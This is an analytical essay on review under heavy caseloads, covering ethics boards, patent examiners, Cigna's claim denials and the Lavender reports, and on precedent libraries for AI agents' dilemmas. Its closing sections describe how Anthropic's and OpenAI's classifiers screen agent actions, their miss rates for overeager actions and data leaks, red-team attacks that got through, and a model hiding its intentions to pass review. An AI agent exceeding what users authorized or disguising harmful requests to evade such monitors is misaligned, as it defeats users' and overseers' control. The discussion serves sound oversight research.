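Sorting cases by risk works only if people agree on which route each case should take. Lee Green, Lowery and colleagues tested this almost by accident when they sought approval for one observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics (*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, 2006). One site exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky.

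Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, or 109 hours per site. About three quarters of the sites asked for at least one resubmission, but only 12% required a change of procedure or substance. Most of the other changes were to the wording of consent forms. Much of the time was therefore not spent deliberating about ethics.

This was a single low-risk study from two decades ago, and the boards might have agreed more about the route for a more dangerous one. Their disagreement still raises doubts about any plan to send agents' hard cases to a committee. The boards chose different routes even though each had trained staff, written regulations and as much time as it wanted, whereas an agent or a night pharmacist would have to make the same choice in minutes.

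Since 2020, US regulations have generally required federally funded studies at several sites to rely on a single ethics board. This saves months of duplicated work and stops boards from contradicting one another about the same study. But the single board can still be wrong, and its mistakes are harder to notice without other boards' decisions to compare.

An overloaded ethics board mostly causes delay, because researchers cannot enrol anyone until it decides. The delay can harm patients who would have benefited from the results, but unreviewed studies still cannot start. Patent examiners work under quotas, which make it harder for them to handle a heavy caseload by delaying decisions.

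### Patent examiners with half the time

The US patent office gives each examiner a set number of hours per application, and that number falls when the examiner is promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to measure the effect of having less time, with data on more than a million applications that the office finished processing between 2002 and 2012.

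Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers rather than comparing busy examiners with less busy ones, who might differ in skill or receive different applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner should not start receiving better ones. Some promotions leave the time allowance unchanged, which helps to separate the effect of time from that of higher rank or pay.

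Examiners gain experience as they rise, so experience could also have explained the higher grant rates. But promotions did not follow a fixed timetable, so Frakes and Wasserman could compare the effects of experience and promotion. In some of their analyses, more years of experience lowered the grant rate, while the relevant promotions raised it abruptly.

A patent examiner promoted from the lowest grade in the comparison to the highest gets about half as much time per application. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that this raises the grant rate by 10 to 19 percentage points, or 15% to 28%, which implies a starting rate of about 67%. Out of every 100 applications, examiners would therefore refuse about 33 with the full time and 14 to 23 with half of it, a drop of around a third to more than half.

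Examiners short of time err toward granting patents because the law requires them to grant one unless they can give reasons for refusing it. To show that an invention is obvious, for example, they may have to find several older documents and explain how an expert would have combined them. Examiners with less time searched less and made fewer obviousness objections.

A higher grant rate does not prove that the extra patents were mistakes, since hurried examiners might stop making petty objections. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at how the same inventions fared in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After an examiner's time fell, the inventions they approved were less likely to also receive patents abroad. This suggests that some of the extra patents were invalid, although foreign offices also make mistakes.

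IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports a later estimate by the same researchers that doubling examination time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This estimate is less certain than the effect of the promotions because nobody has tried the reform.

The patent office also shows that reviewers may work on a case for only a small part of the time it is pending. Applicants may wait several years for a final decision, but an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on the application. Similarly, a committee might take a month to decide an agent's case but discuss it for only twenty minutes.

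### Appeal judges and search warrants

US federal appeal courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges, unlike patent examiners, who work alone. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) studied two of these courts, covering New York and California, after their caseloads suddenly grew by more than 40%. From 2002, the federal board that hears immigration appeals cleared cases faster, and many people who lost there appealed to the courts. Most of these appeals went to the two courts, and caseloads in other regions changed little.

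Huang looked at ordinary civil appeals, such as contract disputes, rather than the immigration cases themselves. There is no obvious reason a surge in immigration cases would make a contract appeal in New York weaker, so if judges in the two flooded courts began to treat civil appeals differently while judges elsewhere did not, the extra workload would be the most likely cause. Huang found that the flooded courts did become less willing to overturn lower-court decisions after the surge began.

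The comparison is valid only if the two groups of courts would otherwise have followed similar paths. People may also have changed which cases they appealed once the courts became slower. And a lower reversal rate could mean either that judges stopped correcting errors or that they stopped interfering with sound decisions. Still, of the caseload studies, this one examines the situation most like that of a committee under pressure. Deliberating in groups of three evidently did not protect the judges from the effect of a heavy caseload, which spread to cases unrelated to the surge. A committee swamped by routine escalations could similarly give less thought to the few dilemmas among them.

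Judges review search warrants alone and much faster. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed records from Utah, where police submit applications electronically and the system logs how long the review takes. Judges eventually approved 98% of applications, and more than 93% on the first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one application in ten within 60 seconds.

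These figures could reflect the merit of the applications as well as the judges' workload, since police may submit only strong applications because they know a judge will read them. Merit explains the short review times less easily. In 60 seconds, a person can read about 240 words, which is less than a page of dense text and leaves no time to think about it. Some applications may be simple enough to review that quickly, but a judge reading at that speed is unlikely to notice an unusual one.

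Under heavier caseloads, patent examiners and appeal courts more often made the decision that took less work. Granting a patent takes less work than refusing it, and upholding a judgment usually takes less explanation than overturning it. If refusing were easier, an overloaded reviewer could become too strict. Organizations that rely on reviewers therefore need to know which decision is easiest. For most permission prompts it is approval, because a refusal stops the agent's work and may require new instructions.

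### Sign-off in seconds

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported an example in which the easy decision was a refusal. Their ProPublica investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

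According to the investigation, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." Many states expect a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature had a legal function even if the doctor added nothing to the decision.

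Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and uses simple code matching rather than AI. It also said the review doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. That timing limits the harm, but it doesn't make the review genuine, and a patient may still have to pay the bill. The reporters found that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistaken denials would probably stand.

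Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that the army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants during the war in Gaza (Abraham, 2024). They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at one stage. By their account, an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

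The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. The officers' account conflicts with the military's on how much the human check involved, and outsiders cannot settle the question without the records.

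If the officers' account is right, the check could not have caught most of the errors. An officer can confirm in 20 seconds that a person is male, but that does not show whether he is a militant. The Cigna doctors had a similar problem, because 1.2 seconds is too short to open a medical file. A rested and conscientious reviewer would have done little better in either case, because the people who designed the procedures left no time for judgement.

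Both reports rely on insiders, and the Cigna report also draws on company documents. Journalists pursued these extreme examples because they were shocking, so the reports don't show how common such reviews are. Neither system acted as an agent.

### Whether required review gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that requiring human review can be worse than useless. His first objection is that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. They follow wrong advice, override correct advice and have trouble telling the two apart. The experiments on doctors and programmers give this objection considerable support.

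He also objects that such a policy lets an agency defend its use of an unreliable system by pointing to the official who signs off on each decision. The public feels safer, so the system faces less opposition and may spread to decisions for which it should never be used. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the official. Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

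Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could examine and challenge both arguments before the agency could go ahead. In the hospital example, the group would have to show that pharmacists on a night shift stop enough of the purchasing agent's wrong cancellations, not merely that a pharmacist approves each one.

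Others reply that catching errors is only one purpose of review. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several more, including explaining a decision, treating the person it affects with dignity and making someone answerable for it. A patient who is denied a scarce drug may want a person to hear their objection, even if the ruling stays the same. A named decision-maker also gives courts and journalists someone to question.

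Appeals provide some of the best evidence for this reply. When Appeals Centre Europe could examine the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Even if its reviewers are no more alert than a programmer answering permission prompts, they see cases that a user has already found worth disputing, along with the user's reasons, and they don't have to answer within seconds. The 59% covers only cases that people brought and platforms documented, so it is not the platforms' overall error rate.

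The reply is convincing when somebody notices the harm and an organization can still repair it, as when a platform restores a post or an insurer pays a claim. A right of appeal does little for the many Cigna patients who were never expected to use it, and nothing for someone killed by mistake. It is also unfair to hold someone accountable for a decision they had no real chance to change. Green is right to ask for evidence that review before an irreversible act works, because a later appeal cannot make up for a check that was too fast to catch anything.

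### How far the comparison with agents goes

Queues should behave in much the same way whether the cases come from agents or from Facebook users. A committee that receives eight cases a week and can decide ten would fall behind if its caseload grew by 33%, as the Oversight Board's did in 2024. Hurry should also affect reviewers in the same way, because its effect depends on how much time they have rather than on who sent the case. Committees will probably still need triage, and the ethics boards' disagreement about a single study suggests that triage will be unreliable even with good rules.

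The comparison fails because an AI agent may not have to wait for a decision. A patent applicant cannot enforce a patent before the office grants it, and a researcher cannot recruit participants without approval. But unless something makes it stop, an agent may finish its task before a committee has received the papers. The Oversight Board faces a similar problem, since a post can do its damage long before a ruling. Meta can still remove the post later, however, while nobody can recover a drug that another patient has already taken.

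A committee's caseload can also grow much faster when the cases come from agents. The two overloaded appeal courts had a rise of just over 40%. Appeals Centre Europe's intake grew ninefold, but over eleven months, which gave it some time to adapt. A company can start ten times as many agents in an afternoon if it has the computing power. Recruiting and training new committee members takes months, so a committee that was keeping up on Monday could be far behind by Friday.

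Another difference is that losing parties bring most cases to courts and appeals bodies, because they know what happened to them and have a reason to complain. When an agent chooses one hospital over another, the losing hospital may not know there was a choice. A short queue of cases could therefore mean either that agents rarely meet dilemmas or that nobody recognizes them.

When a committee falls behind, an operator can slow or pause its agents, as Reid and colleagues propose. The Oversight Board, by contrast, cannot stop people from posting while it catches up, and a court cannot suspend disputes between citizens. Slowing agents costs money and delays useful work, so operators will be tempted to ask the committee to hurry instead. The committee would need the authority to order the slowdown itself, before its members start approving cases they have not read.

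## Tests of precedent libraries

A committee can save time by deciding each kind of case once and using that ruling for later cases. This requires a precedent library, a searchable store of decided cases with the reasons for each ruling. Courts in Britain and the United States have worked this way for centuries, with lawyers and judges finding the cases that apply. The most detailed experiment on an automated version tested individuals and a language model on social media posts. It did not involve committees or dilemmas faced by AI agents.

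### How a library would settle a case

Suppose the hospital group's ethics committee finally meets about the twenty doses and rules that they should have gone to the other hospital. A staff member records the facts, the ruling and the reason for it. The facts are that the clinic's patients could wait three days without harm, the hospital's patients could not wait until morning, no other supplier could deliver in time, and the pharmacist had confirmed the request by phone. The committee's reason is that a promised delivery should be postponed when the delay harms nobody at the clinic and prevents serious harm elsewhere.

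Two months later, another hospital asks at 2 a.m. for fifteen doses that the agent is about to ship to a different clinic. Software searches the library and retrieves the ruling. A person or a program then decides whether the ruling applies by checking the facts that the committee's reasons depended on. The number of doses has changed, but the committee's reasons did not depend on it. If this clinic's patients can also wait and the other facts hold, the agent diverts the doses and records which ruling it followed.

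A third case is the same except that the clinic's patients are halfway through a course of treatment that a missed dose would ruin. A text search would probably still rank the first ruling as the closest match, because the two descriptions share nearly every word. But that ruling depended on the clinic's patients being able to wait, so it does not settle this case. The agent takes a holding action and escalates the case as new. The committee can then add a second ruling, narrow the first one, or overrule it if members now think it was a mistake.

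The record therefore has to include decisive facts that nobody disputed. At the first hearing, everyone may have known that the clinic's patients could wait, so nobody mentioned it. If the record contains only the rule that urgent need outweighs a contract, the agent will divert the doses in the third case too.

### How much work precedent could save

Suppose agents escalate 40 cases a week to a committee that can decide ten. Without a precedent library, the backlog would grow by 30 cases a week. If precedent settles 80% of the cases, only eight reach the committee, and each waits half a week on average. The other 32 can get an answer within minutes, which is especially valuable when a holding action is safe for only an hour.

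A small drop in the 80% makes the wait much longer. If precedent settles 76% of cases, 9.6 a week reach the committee and the average wait rises to two and a half weeks. At 75%, the backlog never clears. The committee may also decide fewer than ten cases a week if the ones left to it are harder. Someone also has to check the matches, which takes ten hours of staff time a week for 40 cases at fifteen minutes each.

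The share of cases that precedent settles should rise as the library grows, provided new kinds of case become rarer. Suppose, for example, that the number of distinct kinds equals the square root of the number of cases seen. The first 10,000 cases then bring 100 kinds, and the next 100 kinds take another 30,000 cases. About one case in 200 is of a new kind after 10,000 cases, and about one in 400 after 40,000.

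The square-root relationship is an assumption, and even if it holds, the committee's work can keep growing. If the total number of cases doubles every six months because the organization keeps adding agents, the number of kinds of case doubles every year. A committee of fixed size would eventually fall behind, though later than it would without the library.

New kinds of case become rarer only while agents keep meeting the same mix of situations. If the hospital group lets its agent negotiate prices as well as arrange deliveries, new kinds of case will be common again at first. On the same assumption, the first 100 negotiations would bring ten new kinds, while 100 more deliveries after the first 10,000 would bring about half of one. New kinds of case have also appeared in content moderation. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that in the second half of 2025,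 about five years after it began work, the Oversight Board issued its first decision on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement and took on its first review of how Meta disables accounts.

People could also exploit the library deliberately. Once buyers at other hospitals learn that "our patients cannot wait until morning" releases scarce doses, some may write it in every request. These requests would look familiar because they match the earlier ruling on every recorded fact. The library would appear to settle more cases while its decisions got worse. The best protection is to check the decisive facts with someone other than the requester, but this uses up some of the time the library saves.

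### Precedents compared with written rules

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first released in 2023) tested whether past decisions guide people and language models better than written rules do. In one task, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5.

Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users for the first task and 60 people from Prolific, a paid survey platform, for the second. Each participant judged a batch of ten cases. Some worked from written guidelines, while others saw the 15 past cases whose text most resembled the new one and marked those that should count as precedents. The most common ruling among the marked cases became the decision, with ties going to the ruling in the most similar case. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, also judged cases by both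 methods.

A decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done, or the average rating given by people with similar experience of toxic posts. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of written rules.

| Group whose judgement participants tried to match | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
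| r/Coronavirus moderators | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games moderators | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but never been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The large gains come from very small samples. The r/Coronavirus result for people comes from one batch of ten comments. If three people judged the batch by each method, as planned, the 23.3-point difference is seven judgements out of thirty. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less in r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, because its moderators are lenient even in ambiguous cases.

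The design of the comparison also gave precedents an advantage. Both groups of toxicity raters had the same written rules, so the rules could not explain how the groups' standards differed. The precedents, however, came from the group whose judgement the participants were trying to match. A more demanding test would give people rules written for that group, or rules and precedents together.

After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own final decision, which did not have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. In r/AmItheAsshole, where binding precedents had not helped, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on the rules. The result in the four groups suggests that a library may achieve little by showing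 reviewers similar cases unless they have to follow them. But the tests compared binding and free decisions only with the rules, not with each other, so the evidence that binding precedents are better is weaker than it first appears.

Chen and Zhang also estimated what would have happened if the search had retrieved fewer than 15 cases. With one or three cases, results were erratic, partly because the search sometimes missed every case with the right ruling. For some groups, accuracy levelled off at three to five cases, while for r/Games it was still improving at ten. The operators of a new library would have trouble choosing how many cases to retrieve, since they could not yet know which answers were correct.

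Participants could not declare a case new. If a participant marked none of the 15 cases as a precedent, the method still adopted the ruling from the most similar one, which the participant had just rejected. That is tolerable for a Reddit comment, which a moderator can restore, but an agent that finds no precedent should escalate the case. A library for agents therefore needs a test with three possible answers: follow the ruling, don't follow it, or escalate. Researchers could take a year of committee decisions, build the library from the first nine months and test it on the last three. They could count how many cases it settled the same way as the committee, how many it settled differently, and how many real dilemmas it failed to escalate.

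The experiment measures accuracy as agreement with earlier decisions, so a library can score well by reproducing a group's prejudices. The score is weak evidence of whether a ruling on a dilemma was wise.

### Building a library before the dilemmas arrive

A new committee has no past decisions to draw on, and its first hard case may come in the middle of the night. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build a library of cases in advance. The work covers legal questions that people might ask a chatbot and starts with 33 cases, many from a Reddit forum for legal advice.

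They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including two law students. The experts saw each question with five styles of response: a warning that the question breaks the rules, a refusal, general advice, a specific answer with facts, and a request for more information. They discussed which responses were appropriate and which facts their choice depended on. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that collects and sells its players' data. The experts wanted to know where the company operated, whether children played the games, what kind of data it collected, and whether its advertisers collected data too.

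GPT-4 then wrote variations of a case, changing one of these facts at a time. In the mobile game case, for example, the advertisers collect no data in one version, collect it for themselves in another, and share it with the company in a third. In the last stage, members of the public rate how appropriate and harmful each response would be, and correct variations that make no sense. Feng and colleagues present this as a proposal with early examples, not as a tested library.

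The method suits the hospital group well. In one afternoon, the committee could rule on a dozen versions of the twenty-dose case, varying how long each group of patients can wait, whether treatment has begun and whether a substitute exists. If its rulings depend on whether treatment has begun, the committee would learn this before any patient is affected. Members would also have time to think, which they might not have with a van waiting.

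However, the variations cover only facts that somebody thought of. A library built this way could cover every combination of waiting times and still contain no ruling on a request from a hospital in a country under sanctions. Hypothetical cases may also get less careful thought than real ones, because a careless ruling on them harms nobody. It would make sense to treat these rulings as provisional until a real case confirms them.

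### How existing boards reuse their decisions

Research ethics boards have tried to build precedent libraries for their own use. Their work resembles deliberative oversight more closely than the Reddit experiment does. *Managing What You Can't Measure*, an article on decision software for such boards, says they have little access even to their own earlier decisions. That may help explain why boards treated the same study so differently across 43 veterans' clinics. The article suggests labelling each study by features such as treatment, disease and level of risk, so that board members can find comparable studies.

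*Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot project to summarize ethics boards' decisions for later use. The team wanted a form that would be comprehensive, valid, searchable and efficient to complete. This proved "more challenging than expected", although they identified features that a workable form would need. The aims conflict because a summary that includes every fact a later board might need takes a long time to write. In Relias Media's *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*, team member Fernandez Lynch said that making precedents searchable was a later step and that she hoped institutions would eventually share their summaries.

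Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a hospital in Toronto, has put into use a more modest version, a "decision bank" of its ethics board's rulings. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes the bank as sorted by themes such as consent, study design and privacy. A board member can browse a theme and judge whether an old ruling is relevant. An AI agent acting overnight, when no board member is available, would need the decisive facts of each ruling in a form that software can compare, which is much harder to produce than a list of rulings by theme.

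Rulings by the Oversight Board already extend to other posts on Meta's platforms. Under the Board's charter, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" for its later panels when the facts and policies are substantially similar, according to CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights law. Separately, Meta must apply a ruling to identical content in a parallel context where that is technically and operationally possible.

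Meta says it first uses the ruling to define identical content, such as another post with the same image, and then defines parallel context, such as the same image shared with the same sentiment. Its operations team works out how to find and act on these posts. The software misses some similar posts because they don't match closely enough.

This is a cautious design. Two copies of a photograph are much easier to match than two requests for scarce medicine, and the condition about context should prevent Meta from removing a news report that condemns the image. However, a ruling reaches few posts beyond near copies. When the first rulings came out, Facebook could not yet say how many other posts they affected (*Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, 2021). That number is needed to measure how much work a ruling saves.

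Meta also decides how far each ruling extends, even when the ruling went against it. An operator with the same power over a precedent library could read unwelcome rulings narrowly and convenient ones broadly. The committee could prevent this by stating in each ruling which facts can differ in later cases without affecting whether the ruling applies, and by checking a sample of cases where the operator applied the ruling or declined to.

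### Cases or principles

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that principles alone leave too much open, although a committee that wrote only general principles and left agents to apply them would avoid this record-keeping. The essay, which Caputo wrote mostly in 2024, compares AI models with judges because both extend past patterns to cases nobody foresaw.

Caputo discusses experiments in which Anthropic trained a model on a single broad principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful content better than one trained on human feedback, although more specific principles gave better control over particular behaviour. Caputo worries that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so people cannot predict how it will apply the phrase to new situations. In the hospital example, an instruction to be fair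 could mean keeping the earlier promise, giving priority to the sicker patients or splitting the doses, and a decided case rules out some of these readings.

Cases also let people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". One committee member may want to send the doses to the sicker patients because that does the most good, and another because there is a duty to rescue. They can rule together in an hour, whereas a debate about the foundations of ethics might never end. But they may disagree on the next case if doing the most good and the duty to rescue require different decisions.

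Sunstein adds that precedents constrain the people who decide. He criticizes *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 ruling in which the US Supreme Court allowed forced sterilization. In his view, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes started from a sweeping idea of public welfare and did not test it properly against earlier cases. But Holmes also supported his ruling with an analogy, so precedent constrains people only if they have to deal with the cases that go against them.

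The most serious difficulty for a library is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. Sunstein accepts that analogy needs an outside standard for which similarities matter. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar point with the example of a father who takes off his hat to show his son how to behave in church. The son can't tell from the act alone which parts to copy. A search for similar text has the same weakness, since it would treat the hospital's first and third cases as nearly identical.

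Caputo therefore favours combining principles with cases, so that principles help to identify the facts that matter and cases show what the principles mean. People would choose principles, a language model would generate borderline cases for applying them, and people would judge those cases. If people who started from different principles reached the same result, that result would become a fixed point for later cases.

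Caputo, who has since begun working with the University of Washington researchers behind both case-based projects, would also drop the stage at which experts choose the important facts, because it excludes other people's views. That seems only partly right for the twenty doses. Without a pharmacist, a group might never learn that a missed dose can ruin a course of treatment. But a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs gives no special authority to decide whether that loss outweighs another patient's need.

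### Wrong matches, old mistakes and conflicting rulings

Fifty agents running on the same model could all misread a ruling on the same night, whereas a pharmacist who misreads it makes one bad decision. One safeguard is a duty to distinguish. Before an agent follows a ruling, it must list how the new case differs and explain why none of the differences affects the committee's reasons. If it can't, the case goes to a person. Chen and Zhang left out written explanations to save labour, so we can't tell from their results whether such a duty would help. A language model could also write a fluent explanation for following a ruling that doesn't fit the case.

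The committee could catch some of these errors by randomly picking cases that precedent had settled and deciding them afresh, without knowing what the agent did. In the 40-case example, one re-hearing a week raises the committee's load from eight cases to nine, which doubles the average wait to a week. If 5% of the 32 cases settled by precedent each week are wrong, a weekly re-hearing finds an error about once every twenty weeks, and the agent makes about 32 wrong decisions in that time. The committee would do better to focus its re-hearings on rulings that agents use often or that lead to irreversible actions. It could also review each new ruling after it has governed ten cases.

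Early mistakes can be hard to remove. The committee makes its first rulings when it has the least experience, yet those rulings may govern thousands of later cases. If the library also stores every case that an agent settles by precedent, it accumulates copies of any mistake. Under the majority rule in Chen and Zhang's experiment, one bad ruling and three copies of it would outvote two later correct rulings. Therefore, only the committee's own decisions should count as precedents.

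Expiry dates would force the committee to reconsider old rulings, but this would take a lot of its time. If a library holds 100 rulings that each expire after a year, about two come back every week, which would use up all the spare capacity in the 40-case example. It might take less time to let a ruling expire when its circumstances change, for instance when the scarce drug becomes plentiful. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers*, an article on medical research, recommends periodically reviewing a series of decided cases together, which would also make inconsistencies easier to see.

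The committee must also be willing to depart from its own rulings. Harvard Medical School's *Ethics Outside the Box* argues that precedent need not bind ethics boards permanently, because a board can explain a justified departure. This works when a board reads the old ruling and doubts it. When an agent follows a ruling automatically, nobody has occasion to doubt it, so re-hearings and expiry dates matter more for agents than for ethics boards. If agents record which ruling they followed each time, the committee can at least trace the cases affected by a ruling it later overturns and reverse those that are still reversible.

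Two sound rulings can also conflict. Suppose urgent need outweighs a contract under one ruling, and nobody may interrupt a treatment that has begun under another. Both apply when a hospital with dying patients asks for doses that a clinic needs to finish a course of treatment. Such overlaps may become more common as the library grows, because 100 rulings form 4,950 pairs and 200 form 19,900.

Chen and Zhang's method settles a conflict by counting the rulings on each side, though they acknowledge that courts would deliberate further. Counting is reasonable for comments on a games forum, but for the doses it would make the result depend on which kind of request had happened to reach the committee more often. Caputo suggests higher-order principles for deciding which value prevails when two conflict, such as stronger protection for basic rights. These would settle some conflicts in advance,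 but where neither they nor past decisions settle the case, the agent should hold the doses and escalate it as a novel dilemma.

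## Tests of delegated review

A precedent library leaves the committee with every case that is new, and someone still has to notice that a case is new. Delegated review could help with both problems. A deputy looks at cases before the committee does, settles most of them and passes on the rest. Delegation takes four main forms:

- A human deputy decides minor cases. The night pharmacist might handle every request for a drug that is in good supply, for example.
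- An AI reviewer screens an agent's actions, lets most of them go ahead and blocks or escalates a few.
- An AI system predicts how the committee would rule, and the agent acts on the prediction.
- An AI system helps committee members reach a decision faster, but the members still decide.

In research ethics, one experienced committee member can already approve a low-risk study, but such human deputies tire and have limited time, like other reviewers. Among the AI forms of delegated review, developers have measured screening in the most detail, though only for single actions by programming agents. In tests of prediction, AI systems imitated ethics committees on written cases, and the main test of assistance used groups of citizens discussing public policy. None of these tests involved a committee ruling on a dilemma an agent faced while operating.

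### How Claude Code's auto mode screens actions

Anthropic's auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. It sorts an agent's actions in three steps. Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later. A classifier reviews everything else, including system commands and web requests.

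The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no on whether to block an action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this quick stage, so review takes little compute. The model then removes false alarms by re-examining each action it would block, reasoning step by step before giving a final answer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision. When its engineers restored this material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorized. When they withheld the user's messages too, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A committee could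 similarly read the messages from the clinic and the other hospital before the agent's account of them.

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way, normally without a person being consulted. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead. Users can also reserve decisions about certain kinds of action for themselves by setting "deny" and "ask" rules, which apply before the classifier runs.

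According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans, so this kind of screening is spreading beyond programming.

The design works better for dangerous commands than for dilemmas. If the hospital's agent tried to divert the twenty doses and the classifier blocked it, the agent would look for an alternative, and the easiest would be to leave the delivery unchanged. The clinic would get the drug, nobody would hear about the other hospital, and the log would record the block as a successful safety check. If the agent chose to honour the contract from the start, the classifier would probably find nothing to block. To handle dilemmas, the classifier needs a third option besides "allow"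 and "block", which is to hold the action and call a person when a conflict first appears.

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

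The second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but more than doubles the misses. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a classifier to catch as well.

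In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission for a much more drastic step that the user had not mentioned. Judging consent is the part of the classifier's job that comes closest to a dilemma. The hospital group told its agent to honour the contract, and someone has to judge whether that instruction covers a night when another hospital has run out.

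Outside testing improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it for two weeks with artificial attacks and shared some that got through. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Results on the unseen set matter because a developer can fix the particular failures it has been shown. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

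### OpenAI's reviewer and tiered schemes

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. A second AI agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions from within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

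In a separate test, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier caught a similar share, 83%, but on different cases. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals rather than false alarms, because users approve nearly everything.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and the results of its actions, and can look up missing facts itself, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. That would help with a case like the twenty doses, where the decisive fact may be in a reply from the clinic, but it also gives the agent's framing more chance to influence the decision. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. A user can then approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer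 checks the retry too and can refuse it if company policy forbids the action. A committee would instead need the final say over its deputy's decisions.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. A dilemma can also arise within an agent's permissions. An agent authorized to schedule deliveries could send the last twenty doses to the clinic without leaving the sandbox, so the reviewer would not check that decision.

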